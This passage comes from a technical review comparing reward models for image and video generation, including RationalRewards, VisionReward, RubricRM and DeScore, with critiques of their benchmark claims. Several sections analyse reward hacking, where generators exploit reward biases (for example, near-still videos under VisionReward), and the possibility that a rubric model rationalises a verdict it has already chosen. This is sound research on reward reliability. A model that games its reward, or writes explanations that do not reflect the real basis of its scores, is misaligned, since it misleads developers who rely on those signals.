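(The discussion in *RationalRewards* gives 62.55 and 66.71 as the results of the two rival rewards on FLUX, but its own table has them under Stable Diffusion.)

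RationalRewards did best with all three generators. It beat Qwen3-VL-32B by 2.4 to 3.9 points, even though the two are equally good at comparing pairs. The team thinks this is because a general VLM gives similar images quite different scores from one query to the next, whereas preference training makes the scores steadier. AutoRubric-T2I's result fits this explanation, since it also shows a general VLM doing much worse with single images.

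The choice of training prompts may also have helped RationalRewards. The team selected prompts for which RationalRewards gave the generator's first images an average score below 3. If the other reward models were used to train generators on the same prompts, those generators were trained on prompts selected using RationalRewards' scores.

The gains didn't extend to every skill. Stable Diffusion improved from 67.0 to 81.5 on attributes such as colour, but its text-rendering score fell from 15.2 to 10.1, even though text rendering is one of the reward's dimensions. MultiReward raised that score to 21.8.

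The image-editing experiments compared RationalRewards with EditReward, a scalar reward model. On ImgEdit-Bench, FLUX.1 Kontext's score rose from 3.52 to 3.66 with EditReward and to 3.84 with RationalRewards. Qwen-Image-Edit's score went from 4.27 to 4.25 with EditReward and to 4.38 with RationalRewards.

### Using the critique to rewrite the prompt

Written criticism can help the generator correct an image. After the generator has made an image, RationalRewards scores it, describes its faults and writes a revised prompt, all in one output. If any dimension scores below 3, the generator tries again with the revised prompt. For example, if the first picture of the cube had three balls, the new prompt might ask for "exactly two blue balls and no other objects", whereas a score of 2 for fit would show only that something was wrong.

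For this purpose, the criticism must be true but doesn't have to give the real reason for the score, because a revised prompt can remove the extra ball even if the ball didn't affect the score.

The table compares this loop with reinforcement learning on RationalRewards scores and with PromptEnhance, which rewrites the prompt before any image is generated.

| Benchmark and generator | Before | PromptEnhance | Reinforcement learning | Critique loop |
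|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgEdit-Bench, FLUX.1 Kontext | 3.52 | – | 3.84 | 4.01 |
| ImgEdit-Bench, Qwen-Image-Edit | 4.27 | – | 4.38 | 4.43 |
| GEdit-Bench, FLUX.1 Kontext | 6.51 | – | 7.37 | 7.23 |
| GEdit-Bench, Qwen-Image-Edit | 7.56 | – | 8.29 | 8.33 |
| PICA-Bench, FLUX.1 Kontext | 41.1 | 45.3 | 44.3 | 48.1 |
| PICA-Bench, Qwen-Image-Edit | 49.7 | 51.0 | 54.1 | 55.7 |

At face value, one round of criticism works about as well as training the generator. The team suggests that generators can already make better images but need more specific prompts to do so.

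How impressive this is depends on which generator the loop used, and *RationalRewards* is inconsistent about that. According to the abstract, the loop needs no changes to the generator's weights, but in the discussion of ImgEdit-Bench, it is described as running on generators already trained with reinforcement learning. The loop raised Kontext's score on that benchmark by 0.49 points without this training and by 0.17 with it, and it lowered the trained model's score on GEdit-Bench.

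On PICA-Bench, which tests whether edits obey physics, rewriting the prompt without seeing the edited image achieved 60% of the loop's gain for Kontext, but only about a fifth for Qwen-Image-Edit. Criticism of the actual image therefore seems to matter much more for Qwen-Image-Edit. But the loop also gives the generator a second attempt, and the comparison doesn't include a second attempt with the original prompt. It also doesn't include a general VLM as the critic, so it can't show whether preference training makes the criticism more useful. The team acknowledges that any generator might benefit from the extra detail in a revised prompt.

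The loop takes little compute to set up. Each critique takes about 0.4 seconds, while the paper reports 384 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning in one place and 16 in another. However, the loop adds a critique to every image and a second generation to many of them, whereas a generator trained with reinforcement learning needs no critic afterwards. As described, the loop also keeps the second image without checking that it is better than the first.

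With further training, RationalRewards also writes short descriptions of the faulty regions in an image, and two other models, GroundingDINO and SAM, find and outline them. The outline shows readers which part of the image the criticism refers to, but it doesn't prove that this part affected the score.

### Does written reasoning resist hacking?

The *RationalRewards* project page says that requiring a reward model to explain its scores ties the reward to meaning and makes it less prone to hacking. It argues that a generator can raise a single number by exploiting a bias, but that this is harder when the reward model must justify each score with visible evidence.

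This assumes that the justification is an independent check, but the same VLM writes the justification and the score, so an image that misleads it can make both wrong. Suppose the prompt asks for two balls and the picture shows three. A VLM that can't count small objects may write that there are two and give the picture full marks. The generator then gets the same reward as for a correct picture, and training reinforces the mistake. Written reasons would help only if the VLM noticed things while writing that it would otherwise have missed.

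Haozhe Wang and colleagues show images that Qwen-Image made at successive stages of training. With a scalar reward, the images get visibly worse as the reward rises, but with RationalRewards they don't. Qwen-Image's benchmark score also fell with MultiReward, from 78.4 to 75.6, which supports the visual evidence.

The RationalRewards paper also plots the reward on held-out prompts beside scores on outside benchmarks, and the two rise together when RationalRewards provides the reward. This is a much better test than reward variance, which the paper also plots. The variance shrinks during training, and the paper takes this as a sign of convergence, whereas RewardDance's developers took low variance as a sign of reward hacking. Agreement with an outside benchmark is evidence that the generator was improving over that stretch of training, but it doesn't show that the written reasons caused the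 improvement.

Comparing the rewards doesn't isolate the effect of the written reasons either. MultiReward produces no text, but it also differs from RationalRewards in its models and training data. EditReward is a closer match because it learned from the same collection of edits, but the version of RationalRewards in the main experiments has a newer backbone. EditReward also shows little sign of the failure that the argument predicts. Training with it raised Kontext's score on GEdit-Bench from 6.51 to 6.88 and Qwen-Image-Edit's from 7.56 to 7.77, so a scalar reward can improve a generator, though by less than RationalRewards did.

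The CrossPairs experiment by Su and colleagues, which also used DiffusionNFT, suggests another explanation for the difference. In that experiment, a change in the training data was enough to determine whether a scalar reward improved the generator or made it worse.

Training with a reward that gives written reasons can also make a generator worse at something the reward is meant to encourage, as the drop in Stable Diffusion's text rendering shows. The drop may be reward hacking, or the generator may have lost some of its ability if few training prompts asked for lettering. It would be hacking if the reward for text rendering rose while the lettering got worse, but the team reports only the combined reward.

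The team already has most of what a fairer test would need. Its Qwen2.5-VL-7B version of RationalRewards has the same backbone as EditReward and was trained partly on the same data. The team could train one generator with each reward model and have people rate the images at regular intervals until quality stopped improving. This would remove the difference in backbone. A scoring head trained on the same filtered pairs would also remove the difference in data.

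## VisionReward, UnifiedReward-Flex and RubricRM: scores built from stated criteria

A reward model can also calculate its score from judgements on a list of stated criteria instead of using free-form reasoning. A reader can then repeat the calculation. VisionReward (December 2024, published at the AAAI conference in 2026) answers nearly the same yes-or-no questions about every image and adds up the weighted answers. UnifiedReward-Flex (February 2026) and RubricRM (August 2026) choose new criteria for each prompt, but only RubricRM has a formula that connects them to the verdict.

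### VisionReward: a weighted sum of answers

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, break the judgement of an image into 61 questions and of a video into 64. Most questions belong to a graded series. For clarity, the series asks whether an image is very clear, whether it is clear, whether it avoids being blurry, and whether it avoids being completely blurry. Trained annotators supplied about five million answers for 48,000 images and 33,000 videos, agreeing with one another about 89% of the time. Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned a VLM, CogVLM2, to answer "yes" or "no". The score is

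$$R = \sum_{i} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the answer to question $i$ is "yes" and 0 if it is "no", and $w_i$ is the weight of that question.

The team found the weights by taking pairs with known human preferences and fitting a logistic regression to the differences between the two sets of answers. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the weighted sum as the score. The regression used 44,000 image pairs and 1,795 video pairs, but it needs far fewer because it fits only about 60 numbers. On HPDv2, accuracy was 77.6% with 200 training pairs and levelled off at 81.3% with 4,000.

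The team phrased the questions so that "yes" should always be the better answer. Some weights still came out negative because the answers overlap (a very clear image is also clear). The fitting procedure sets these negative weights to zero.

The weights below are VisionReward's own, and the answers are invented for the two pictures of a red cube and blue balls.

| Question | Weight | Image A, correct but dull | Image B, one ball too many |
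|---|---|---|---|
| Does the image show the prompt? | 2.354 | Yes | No |
| Is the image not monotonous? | 0.211 | No | Yes |
| Is the main subject prominent? | 0.131 | Yes | Yes |
| Are the colours bright? | 0.076 | No | Yes |
| Are the lighting and shadows very beautiful? | 0.000 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 2.485 | 0.418 |

The difference of 2.067 gives an 89% chance that people prefer A. If the model overlooks the third ball and answers "yes" to the first question for B as well, B's score becomes 2.772 and B wins, even though the sum is still correct.

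This simple formula loses little accuracy. VisionReward ranked 81.7% of HPDv2's pairs correctly, against 83.3% for HPSv2, which was trained on that dataset. On GenAI-Bench video it reached 74.4%, one point behind PickScore, a scorer for still images. On the team's own benchmark of longer videos, it scored 72.1% against 62.5% for the next best model, but the three generators used for that benchmark had also made most of VisionReward's training videos.

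### What the weights reveal

In the image model, the prompt question accounts for about half of the total weight. All the other weights add up to 2.244, so if the answer is strictly yes or no, an image that matches its prompt scores higher than any image that doesn't. The answer comes from a separate model, VQAScore, and the paper doesn't report its accuracy on this question. A "no" also doesn't show whether the cube or the balls are wrong. This half of the score is therefore as hard to interpret as a single number from a scoring head.

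Of the 60 questions with published results, 27 have a weight of zero, including all four about realistic detail. A zero weight means that the model's answers to a question don't help to predict preferences once it has answered the others, so people may still care about realism.

A more serious problem is that the video weights barely reward motion. All four questions about how much an object moves have a weight of zero, and the two camera-motion questions with nonzero weights add at most 0.164 to a possible total of about 6.3. Completely realistic movement is worth 0.439 on its own. A generator trained on this score can therefore make its videos almost still with little loss in score, and still videos are also easier to keep stable. That is roughly what happened when Xu and colleagues trained CogVideoX-5B with direct preference optimisation. Its overall VisionReward score rose from 4.30 to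 4.52, but the motion part fell from 0.053 to 0.034.

To fix this, the team trains only on pairs in which the preferred video scores at least as well as the other on every dimension. With these pairs, the overall score reached 4.57 and prompt alignment rose instead of falling. The motion part recovered only to 0.042, still lower than before training.

All four safety questions for video also have a weight of zero. Their answers did not correlate with human preference, presumably because almost every video was harmless. A developer who reads the weights would know not to use this score to filter out harmful videos. A scalar model trained on the same preferences might also fail to penalize harmful videos, but a developer couldn't tell that from its weights.

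### Where a fixed list fails

The same questions don't suit every prompt. An image gets up to 0.311 for being rich and not monotonous, and another 0.077 for colours that aren't dark. A plain logo or a night scene can therefore score lower, even when the user requested one. A video gets 0.145 for containing letters, even if the user didn't request any.

*AutoRubric-T2I* makes the list easier to build but still applies it to every prompt. A VLM explains the human choices in 256 pairs and turns its explanations into general rules. A logistic regression with a penalty on the total size of the weights,

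$$\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

then removes redundant rules, and the VLM proposes new ones from the pairs that the remaining rules rank wrongly. The VLM itself needs no training. It scores an image on each rule by its probability of answering "yes", which gives finer differences than VisionReward's ones and zeros.

Another approach is to write a separate checklist for each prompt, as the FIRM-Video pipeline does for instruction following. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) does this for images, with about 18 questions per prompt on requested content and two or three on unwanted additions. Whether an addition is unwanted depends on what the user meant. Adding a woman to a country road is a fair artistic choice if the prompt asks for the road "in an Impressionist style", but an extra object can spoil a minimalist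 picture. A language model therefore labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the questions about additions count only for strict prompts. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts, and the model agreed with them about strictness on 89.5%.

Ban and colleagues put the checklist scores and a learned preference score on a common scale and give each a weight of 1, rather than fitting the weights. Training FLUX.2-dev on this combined reward raised its rating on a public voting site from about 1,133 to 1,202, which corresponds to winning roughly 60% of votes against the original. They kept the preference score because checklists miss much of what makes a picture attractive. But when they trained on a preference score alone, image quality soon stopped improving and then fell while the score kept rising.

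### UnifiedReward-Flex: criteria chosen for each pair

UnifiedReward-Flex compares two images or two videos. According to *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, it always covers three dimensions, which for images are fit with the prompt, visual quality and aesthetics. It writes criteria for each dimension to suit the prompt and what the candidates show. It can also add a dimension. For a picture of a child healing a wounded kirin, a creature from East Asian myth, it added "Narrative & Interaction" to judge whether the scene looked like healing or just two figures side by side. It names a winner for each dimension and then an overall winner.

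Training began with a version of UnifiedReward-Think built on Qwen3-VL. GPT-5.2 wrote comparisons in the new format for 45,000 image pairs and 45,000 video pairs, and the model learned to imitate them. In the second stage, the model wrote two comparisons for each new pair, and direct preference optimisation taught it to favour the better one. If only one comparison reached the right verdict, it counted as better. If both did, GPT-5.2 chose the one with better reasoning and people checked its choice. If neither did, the team discarded both.

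| Model | GenAI-Bench, images | Multimodal RewardBench 2, images | GenAI-Bench, video | MJ-Bench-Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-Think | 72.3 | 66.0 | 80.3 | 70.9 |
| Flex, first stage only | 71.5 | 67.5 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| Flex, without pairs where both verdicts were right | 72.0 | 68.4 | 80.6 | 70.3 |
| Flex, complete | 73.4 | 69.2 | 82.5 | 72.0 |

Flexible criteria alone didn't make the model reliably more accurate. After the first stage, it scored below UnifiedReward-Think on three of the four tests. Training on comparisons in which both verdicts were right then added between 0.8 and 1.9 points. A reward for the verdict alone couldn't have ranked one response above the other in those comparisons, so the gain is some evidence that judging the reasoning helps. But they also gave the model more training examples, and the ablation doesn't control for that.

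### From pairwise verdicts to a training signal

Because UnifiedReward-Flex only compares, the score of an image depends on the other images in its group. For FLUX.1-dev, the generator made nine images per prompt. The reward model compared all 36 pairs, and each image's reward was its share of wins. GRPO then used a weighted mixture of two advantages:

$$A = \alpha A_{\mathrm{dim}} + (1-\alpha) A_{\mathrm{overall}}$$

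$A_{\mathrm{dim}}$ comes from the average win rate on the three standard dimensions, and $A_{\mathrm{overall}}$ comes from the overall verdicts. An added dimension such as "Narrative & Interaction" can affect training only through $A_{\mathrm{overall}}$, since it doesn't appear in every comparison.

The team varied $\alpha$, which is the closest this work comes to testing weights. On UniGenBench, FLUX.1-dev scored 71.1 with overall verdicts alone, 73.4 with the three dimensions alone and 74.0 with the chosen mixture, $\alpha = 0.7$. The overall verdict, together with any added dimension, therefore contributed about half a point. The criteria that the model adapts within the standard dimensions may matter more, but the team didn't test them separately.

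The generator started at 59.4 on that benchmark, so the total gain was large. Training with UnifiedReward-Think raised the score to 68.9, while training with HPSv3 lowered it to 58.0. However, the training prompts came from the same benchmark. On two other benchmarks, T2I-CompBench and GenEval, FLUX.1-dev gained 2.8 and 7.4 points, and the lead over UnifiedReward-Think shrank to 1.3 and 1.4 points.

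For video, training Wan2.1 with flexible criteria raised its VBench score for the amount of movement from 58.6 to 70.8, whereas training with VideoReward lowered it to 41.6. The flexible criteria may have helped because the reward model can give weight to movement when the prompt describes a fight and leave it out when the prompt describes a portrait. However, they also made training slower.

### RubricRM: weights and score levels

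In Kan and colleagues' design, the model receives a prompt and two images and first writes a rubric, which consists of three to five dimensions with weights that add up to 100%. It then scores both images from 0 to 4 on each dimension. The image with the higher weighted sum wins:

$$S(I) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, s_i(I)$$

where $s_i(I)$ is the score of image $I$ on dimension $i$. For image editing, the model also receives the original picture. In one published example, the prompt asks for a flooded cranberry bog with geese flying in a V.

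| Dimension | Weight | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt adherence | 30% | 4 | 2 |
| Realism and detail | 30% | 4 | 1 |
| Composition and aesthetics | 20% | 4 | 1 |
| Logical consistency | 20% | 4 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 4.00 | 1.10 |

The sums are right. But image B shows the bog as horizontal stripes, and the model criticises the stripes under prompt adherence, composition and logical consistency, although the instructions require each dimension to cover a separate aspect. These three dimensions carry 70% of the weight and the stripes lower the score on all of them, so the weights alone don't show how much a fault affects the total.

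The published outputs also omit the descriptions that the design calls for at each score level of each dimension. The model instead relies on a general scale in its instructions, from 0 for "failed" to 4 for "excellent".

Training used about 32,000 pairs for generation and 31,000 for editing, with a separate model for each task. As with RationalRewards, a larger model wrote the examples after being given the human choice. RubricRM used Gemini 3.1 Pro for this. The team discarded any example whose weighted sums favoured the wrong image. In the first stage of training, RubricRM learned to imitate complete examples.

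The second stage was GRPO with the rubric held fixed, so the model practised only the scoring. Let $\Delta_i$ be the reference score of image A minus that of image B on dimension $i$, and $\hat\Delta_i$ the same difference in the model's scores. The reward is

$$R = \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i \left(1 - \frac{|\hat\Delta_i - \Delta_i|}{8}\right)$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if both differences favour the same image or are both ties, 0.6 if only one of them is a tie, and 0.1 if they favour opposite images. In one case, the model picked the right image but reversed a dimension with a weight of 30%. It earned 0.63, whereas matching the reference on that dimension would have earned it 0.91.

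This reward trains the model to match reference scores on each dimension, but those scores come from Gemini, not from people. Because the rubric is fixed, GRPO never improves the choice of dimensions or weights. RubricRM's weights imitate Gemini's, whereas VisionReward uses the weights that best predict human choices. The only check on RubricRM's weights is that the final sum had to be higher for the correct image.

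The team also skips any group whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.05, to keep GRPO from magnifying tiny differences. Without this filter, the rewards collapsed late in training.

### Does the rubric itself help?

RationalRewards lacked a comparison with a model trained on the same preferences without reasons. Kan and colleagues trained such a model. The table gives results for the nine-billion-parameter versions as percentages.

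| Model | Multimodal RewardBench 2, generation | GenAI-Bench, images | Multimodal RewardBench 2, editing | EditScore's benchmark, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 66.9 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 72.0 |
| Trained on labels only | 66.4 | 71.1 | 69.2 | 83.9 |
| Trained on rubrics, first stage | 70.3 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 85.1 |
| RubricRM, both stages | 72.0 | 74.1 | 75.4 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 73.9 | 74.9 | 81.6 |

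Rubrics added between 1.2 and 4.6 points over labels alone. The four-billion-parameter version gained more on generation, but on EditScore's benchmark it scored two points higher with labels alone. On the editing part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, RubricRM beat the specialised EditReward model by eight points. Its half-point lead over Gemini there is well within sampling error.

This is good evidence that the model learned something from the written examples that it didn't learn from the labels. It is weaker evidence for rubrics in particular, because the examples also passed on the visual judgement of a much stronger model. Free-form explanations by Gemini might have helped as much, but the team didn't test them.

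### How much a reader can check

VisionReward's answers fully determine its score, so they accurately explain the score, but they may not accurately describe the image or video. On a set of test videos, the model's answers to "Is the image quality very stable?" matched the annotators' only 43% of the time, yet the question has one of the larger weights, at 0.269. The answers evidently help to predict preference, but they don't measure what the annotators understood by the question, so a reader who takes the question literally would misunderstand that part of the score. The model may apply a stricter or looser standard than the annotators, or it may be responding to general quality.

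UnifiedReward-Flex gives readers less to check. In a published comparison of two videos of a woman pouring water, the prompt required the camera to stay still. These are the scores for the first dimension, fit with the prompt.

| Criterion | Video 1 | Video 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera stays still | 1 | 9 |
| Pouring looks right | 9 | 1 |
| Subject and setting | 6 | 4 |
| Hands and grip | 7 | 3 |

Each row adds up to 10, so the scores divide points between the two videos rather than rating each one separately. Video 1 wins the dimension, which matches its lead of 23 to 17 when the rows are added with equal weight. But the output includes no weights, and Video 2 would win if the camera instruction counted more than 1.75 times as much as each of the other criteria.

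RubricRM removes this ambiguity by stating the weights, but it receives both images before it sets those weights. It could pick the winner first and then write a rubric that favours that image. Writing the rubric from the prompt alone would prevent this. Ban and colleagues write their checklists from the prompt alone, before the generator has made any images.

The weights also vary from one attempt to the next. Kan and colleagues had RubricRM write five rubrics for each instruction and matched similar dimensions across them. The weights of matched dimensions differed by 0.10 on average for generation and 0.11 for editing. They call this difference small, but it can change which image wins a close comparison. If image A scores 4 for fit and 2 for looks, and image B scores 2 and 4, A wins by 3.1 to 2.9 when fit has 55% of the weight, but loses by the same margin when fit has 45%.

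The choice of dimensions also depends on the teacher. For 400 comparisons, the team gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna the same images and the same human choice. On average, only about half of the dimensions in two teachers' rubrics overlapped. All three could justify the same preference, so where their rubrics really conflict, at most one can match the reasons of the people who made the choice.

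None of these experiments changes a rubric and measures the effect on RubricRM's verdicts. A developer could keep its scores and replace its weights with equal ones. If accuracy stayed the same, the weights would be contributing little to it. A stricter test would edit the rubric before the model scores the images, for example by moving 30 points of weight from prompt fit to appearance. The score on each dimension should then stay the same, and only the weighted totals should change. If the scores shifted to preserve the original winner, they would be the result of the verdict and not the basis for it. Kan and colleagues warn that the dimensions, weights and scores are not "guaranteed causal explanations" of a decision.

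## DeScore and Z-Reward: separating the reasoning from the score

RubricRM's verdict follows by arithmetic from what the model writes. Two other designs from 2026 deliberately loosen the connection between text and score. *Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) introduces DeScore, a video reward model that writes its reasoning and then uses a scoring head to produce the number. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) describes a large image reward model that reasons and a smaller one trained to give the same scores without writing anything. Both teams think that reasoning improves the score but that a score written as text is hard to train and use.

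### What goes wrong when the score is a token

Suppose the correct rating is 5 and a model gives the token "5" a probability of 0.2. The usual fine-tuning loss is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$, whether the remaining 0.8 is on "4" or on "1". The loss treats the five ratings as unrelated categories, so it penalizes a near miss as much as a large error. Reinforcement learning can similarly make a bad rating less likely without indicating whether the rating should have been higher or lower.

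The Bradley-Terry loss determines which way each score should move. If two videos have scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 0.69. If people did prefer the first, the gradient pushes its score up and the second score down, each with a strength of $1 - 0.69 = 0.31$. If they preferred the second, the directions reverse and the strength rises to 0.69.

This criticism doesn't apply equally to every generative reward model. VideoScore2's training reward gives partial credit for ratings that are off by one, so it takes distance into account. UnifiedReward-Think's final answer is only a choice of winner, with no numerical rating from which to measure distance.

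Whole-number ratings also hide small differences. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a model whose underlying estimates are 3.8 for one image and 4.2 for another may write "4" for both. In GRPO, the two outputs then get the same reward, although one may be closer to the human rating.

A third problem is that GRPO gives the whole text one reward, so a low reward doesn't distinguish poor reasoning from good reasoning followed by the wrong score. Yuan Wang and colleagues add that longer texts make training noisier, and offer a proof that the variance of the gradient grows at least in proportion to the number of tokens. The proof adds up the contributions of all tokens, but the GRPO loss in the same paper divides by the length of the text, which removes that growth. The proof also assumes that the reward is independent of the text, in which case there would be nothing to learn. The concern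 is still reasonable, because hundreds of tokens that had no effect on the score all receive the same credit or blame.

### How DeScore works

DeScore starts from Qwen3-VL-8B and scores one video at a time for how well it fits the prompt. The model works out what the prompt requires, describes the video, and rates five dimensions (subject, dynamics, camera, environment and style) from 0 to 2. A special token follows this written reasoning, and a scoring head converts the model's internal representation at that token into the score. That representation can draw on the prompt, the video and the reasoning.

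Yuan Wang and colleagues at Kuaishou, the University of Science and Technology of China and the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained DeScore on 22,000 pairs of videos that annotators had compared on similar dimensions. In the first stage, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote reasoning for each video, and the team kept only texts that implied the same preference as the human label. The team then trained the model and the scoring head on these texts with the Bradley-Terry loss.

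A scoring head trained this way could rely on the text alone, because the filter had already made the text agree with the label. To prevent this, the team removes the reasoning from a random share of the training examples, so the head has to score those videos from the prompt and the frames. In the example with the red cube and two blue balls, a head that has also learned from frames has a chance of correcting a miscount in the reasoning, which a head that has learned only from text would repeat.

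The second stage trains the reasoning and the score together, but with separate losses. For each video in a pair, the model writes eight texts. GRPO rewards a text for its format, its length and the share of its dimension ratings that match the reference ratings, which appear to come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scoring head's number plays no part in this reward. Instead, the head has its own Bradley-Terry loss, which gives the total

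$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} - \frac{0.005}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \ln \sigma(s_i^w - s_i^l)$$

where $s_i^w$ and $s_i^l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected videos, each calculated after the $i$-th text about that video. The small factor brings the two gradients to a similar scale. The Bradley-Terry term can change how the model uses a text that it has already written, but only GRPO directly rewards it for writing a different one.

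The team says that the length reward discourages excessive length, but the reward is zero below 500 tokens, rises in steps, and stays at its maximum from 2,000 tokens upwards, so a text of 10,000 tokens would earn as much as one of 2,000.

### Three designs on one backbone

For comparison, the team trained a discriminative version with a scoring head and no reasoning, and a generative version that writes its reasoning before its verdict. Both use Qwen3-VL-8B. The table gives preference accuracy in per cent, excluding ties.

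| Version | Team's own test set | GenAI-Bench, video | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 58.8 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| DeScore, first stage without masking | 61.5 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| DeScore, first stage | 65.6 | 68.5 | 67.2 |
| Generative | 68.3 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| DeScore, second stage with GRPO only | 69.1 | 75.4 | 64.8 |
| DeScore, second stage without the first | 72.0 | 74.8 | 74.1 |
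| DeScore, complete | 73.4 | 76.5 | 76.8 |

On VideoGen-RewardBench, DeScore beats the discriminative version by 17.9 points, but not all of that lead is due to reasoning, because the discriminative version had only the first stage of training and learned nothing from Gemini. When DeScore has also had only the first stage, it leads by 8.3 points, which is a better estimate of the combined effect of reasoning and masking. Reasoning without masking adds 6.5 points.

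DeScore beat the generative version by 5.6 points, even though both known differences in the set-up should have favoured the generative version. The generative version compares both videos at once, which often helps, and the team gave it extra data during GRPO so that training would converge. However, the team may have tuned DeScore more carefully.

The Bradley-Terry term in the second stage matters most on VideoGen-RewardBench, where removing it lowers performance by 12 points and leaves the model worse than it was after the first stage. The team thinks this happens because the reasoning changes while the head is still adapted to the old reasoning. But on GenAI-Bench, removing the term lowers performance by only 1.1 points, so the effect depends heavily on the videos.

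VideoReward, which writes no reasoning, reached 72.2% on VideoGen-RewardBench in the same tests, slightly better than the generative version and only 4.6 points below DeScore. It did so with a quarter of the parameters and an older backbone. However, it was trained on 182,000 comparisons, about eight times as many as DeScore, annotated under the same scheme as the benchmark. The discriminative version's 58.9% is therefore evidence only about scoring heads trained on DeScore's small dataset. In MSRL's experiments, a scoring head on a model of the same size reached 76.4% on this benchmark, although the labels there concerned overall quality.

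So the evidence favours reasoning mainly as a way to get more out of scarce human labels. It is less clear whether reasoning would still help a scorer with DeScore's backbone and all of VideoReward's data, because nobody has trained one for this comparison.

DeScore also improved a video generator, Wan2.1 with 1.3 billion parameters. After training with GRPO, the generator's VBench score for aesthetic quality rose from 54.7% to 64.5%, and its score for amount of movement from 52.7% to 54.1%. Training with direct preference optimisation had similar effects. The team didn't train the generator with any other reward model, so these results don't show that DeScore works better than other reward models. The team warns that DeScore may miss implausible motion and visual artefacts, because it learned to judge only how well a video matches its prompt.

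### Why the same models score so differently

Yuan Wang and colleagues also tested several existing models, some of which scored far below their earlier results. The table's earlier figures come from *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, except VideoScore2's, which comes from He and colleagues. All figures are percentages without ties.

| Model | GenAI-Bench, earlier | GenAI-Bench, re-test | VideoGen-RewardBench, earlier | VideoGen-RewardBench, re-test |
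|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 73.3 | 72.8 | 73.9 | 72.2 |
| VisionReward | 73.1 | 72.4 | 68.2 | 61.1 |
| UnifiedReward | 77.2 | 68.6 | 79.3 | 56.4 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 82.3 | 70.9 | 80.5 | 58.2 |
| VideoScore2 | – | 61.6 | 63.7 | 49.7 |

VideoReward and VisionReward, which give every video a finely graded score, hardly change on GenAI-Bench, so the two groups seem to be using much the same videos and votes. UnifiedReward-Think loses 11.4 points on GenAI-Bench and 22.3 on VideoGen-RewardBench.

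Part of the second loss comes from a change of labels. On VideoGen-RewardBench, Yibin Wang and colleagues used the labels for overall quality, whereas Yuan Wang and colleagues used the labels for text alignment, because that is what DeScore judges. Yuan Wang's group tested VideoReward on its text-alignment score but UnifiedReward-Think on its overall verdict. UnifiedReward-Think could therefore be marked wrong for choosing the video that looks and moves better, even if people also preferred that video overall. VisionReward's overall score had the same disadvantage and lost 7.1 points, which gives a rough idea of the size of this effect.

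A switch from pairwise to pointwise judgement probably accounts for nearly all of UnifiedReward's loss on GenAI-Bench. The change of labels can't explain it, because each pair in that benchmark has only one vote. The re-test used UnifiedReward's score for single videos. In Li and colleagues' tests on the same videos, switching to pointwise judgement lowered a later version's result by 9.5 points, close to the 8.6-point gap between the two results for the original UnifiedReward.

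*Think, then Score* is less clear about UnifiedReward-Think. An appendix correctly describes it as a pairwise model, but the paper's metric defines accuracy by comparing two pointwise scores.

The results with ties suggest that the re-test did not simply use the model's pairwise verdicts. Random scores reach 33.7% on GenAI-Bench with ties included, so people had a clear preference in at most 67.4% of the pairs. A model that never calls a tie and is right on 70.9% of those pairs would score at most 47.8% with ties included, but the re-test reports 54.8%. The procedure must therefore have allowed ties, even though UnifiedReward-Think learned only to name a winner. The team may have compared scores taken from the model's text, in which case equal scores would count as errors on pairs where people had a preference.

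If UnifiedReward-Think lost about as much from pointwise scoring as UnifiedReward, that protocol would explain most of the 11-point gap on GenAI-Bench. Pointwise scoring and the change of labels would together explain perhaps 16 of the 22 points on VideoGen-RewardBench. These estimates come from other models, and a model that has learned only to compare might lose more when it scores videos one at a time.

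Other tests support the higher figures. Qunzhong Wang and colleagues, who developed VR-Thinker, came within two points of them on both benchmarks using eight frames. Their paper and *Think, then Score* share three co-authors and both involve Kuaishou's Kling team, so rivalry between companies probably doesn't explain the gap. Frame sampling probably doesn't either, because the number of frames made little difference in the VR-Thinker tests. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, which shares authors with UnifiedReward-Think, reports 80.3% on GenAI-Bench with the videos in random order.

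VideoScore2's 49.7% is also hard to interpret. It is no better than chance, but the same model reached 61.7% on the DeScore team's own test set, which also concerns fit with the prompt. If the re-test used only the whole numbers that VideoScore2 writes, without He and colleagues' finer scores, many pairs would have tied. For example, if 30% of the decided pairs tied and ties counted as errors, a model that ranked 71% of the rest correctly would score 49.7%. The paper doesn't say which kind of score the team used.

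Accuracies that include ties are even harder to compare, because the threshold for a tie varies between papers. Liu and colleagues search for the threshold that gives the highest accuracy, He and colleagues count two scores as tied when they differ by less than 5% of the scale, and Yuan Wang and colleagues use a fixed threshold but don't state its value.

These differences affect the ranking. DeScore's 76.5% on GenAI-Bench is higher than UnifiedReward-Think's score in the re-test, but about four points lower than the score the VR-Thinker paper reports for UnifiedReward-Think. DeScore has the practical advantage that it can score a single video, while UnifiedReward-Think needs a second one for comparison.

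### Z-Reward: a teacher that reasons and a student that doesn't

Jin and colleagues, at Alibaba and Nankai University, score images on text alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. Each dimension has a rubric with five levels and 15 to 20 example images per level. Annotators rate images from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. They then compare images made from the same prompt and move a rating by half a point if two images at the same level differ visibly.

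The rubric's example images alone would take about 300,000 tokens, too many to give a reward model with every request. The model also judges one image at a time, while the annotators could compare several candidates. It therefore has to learn the scale from the ratings.

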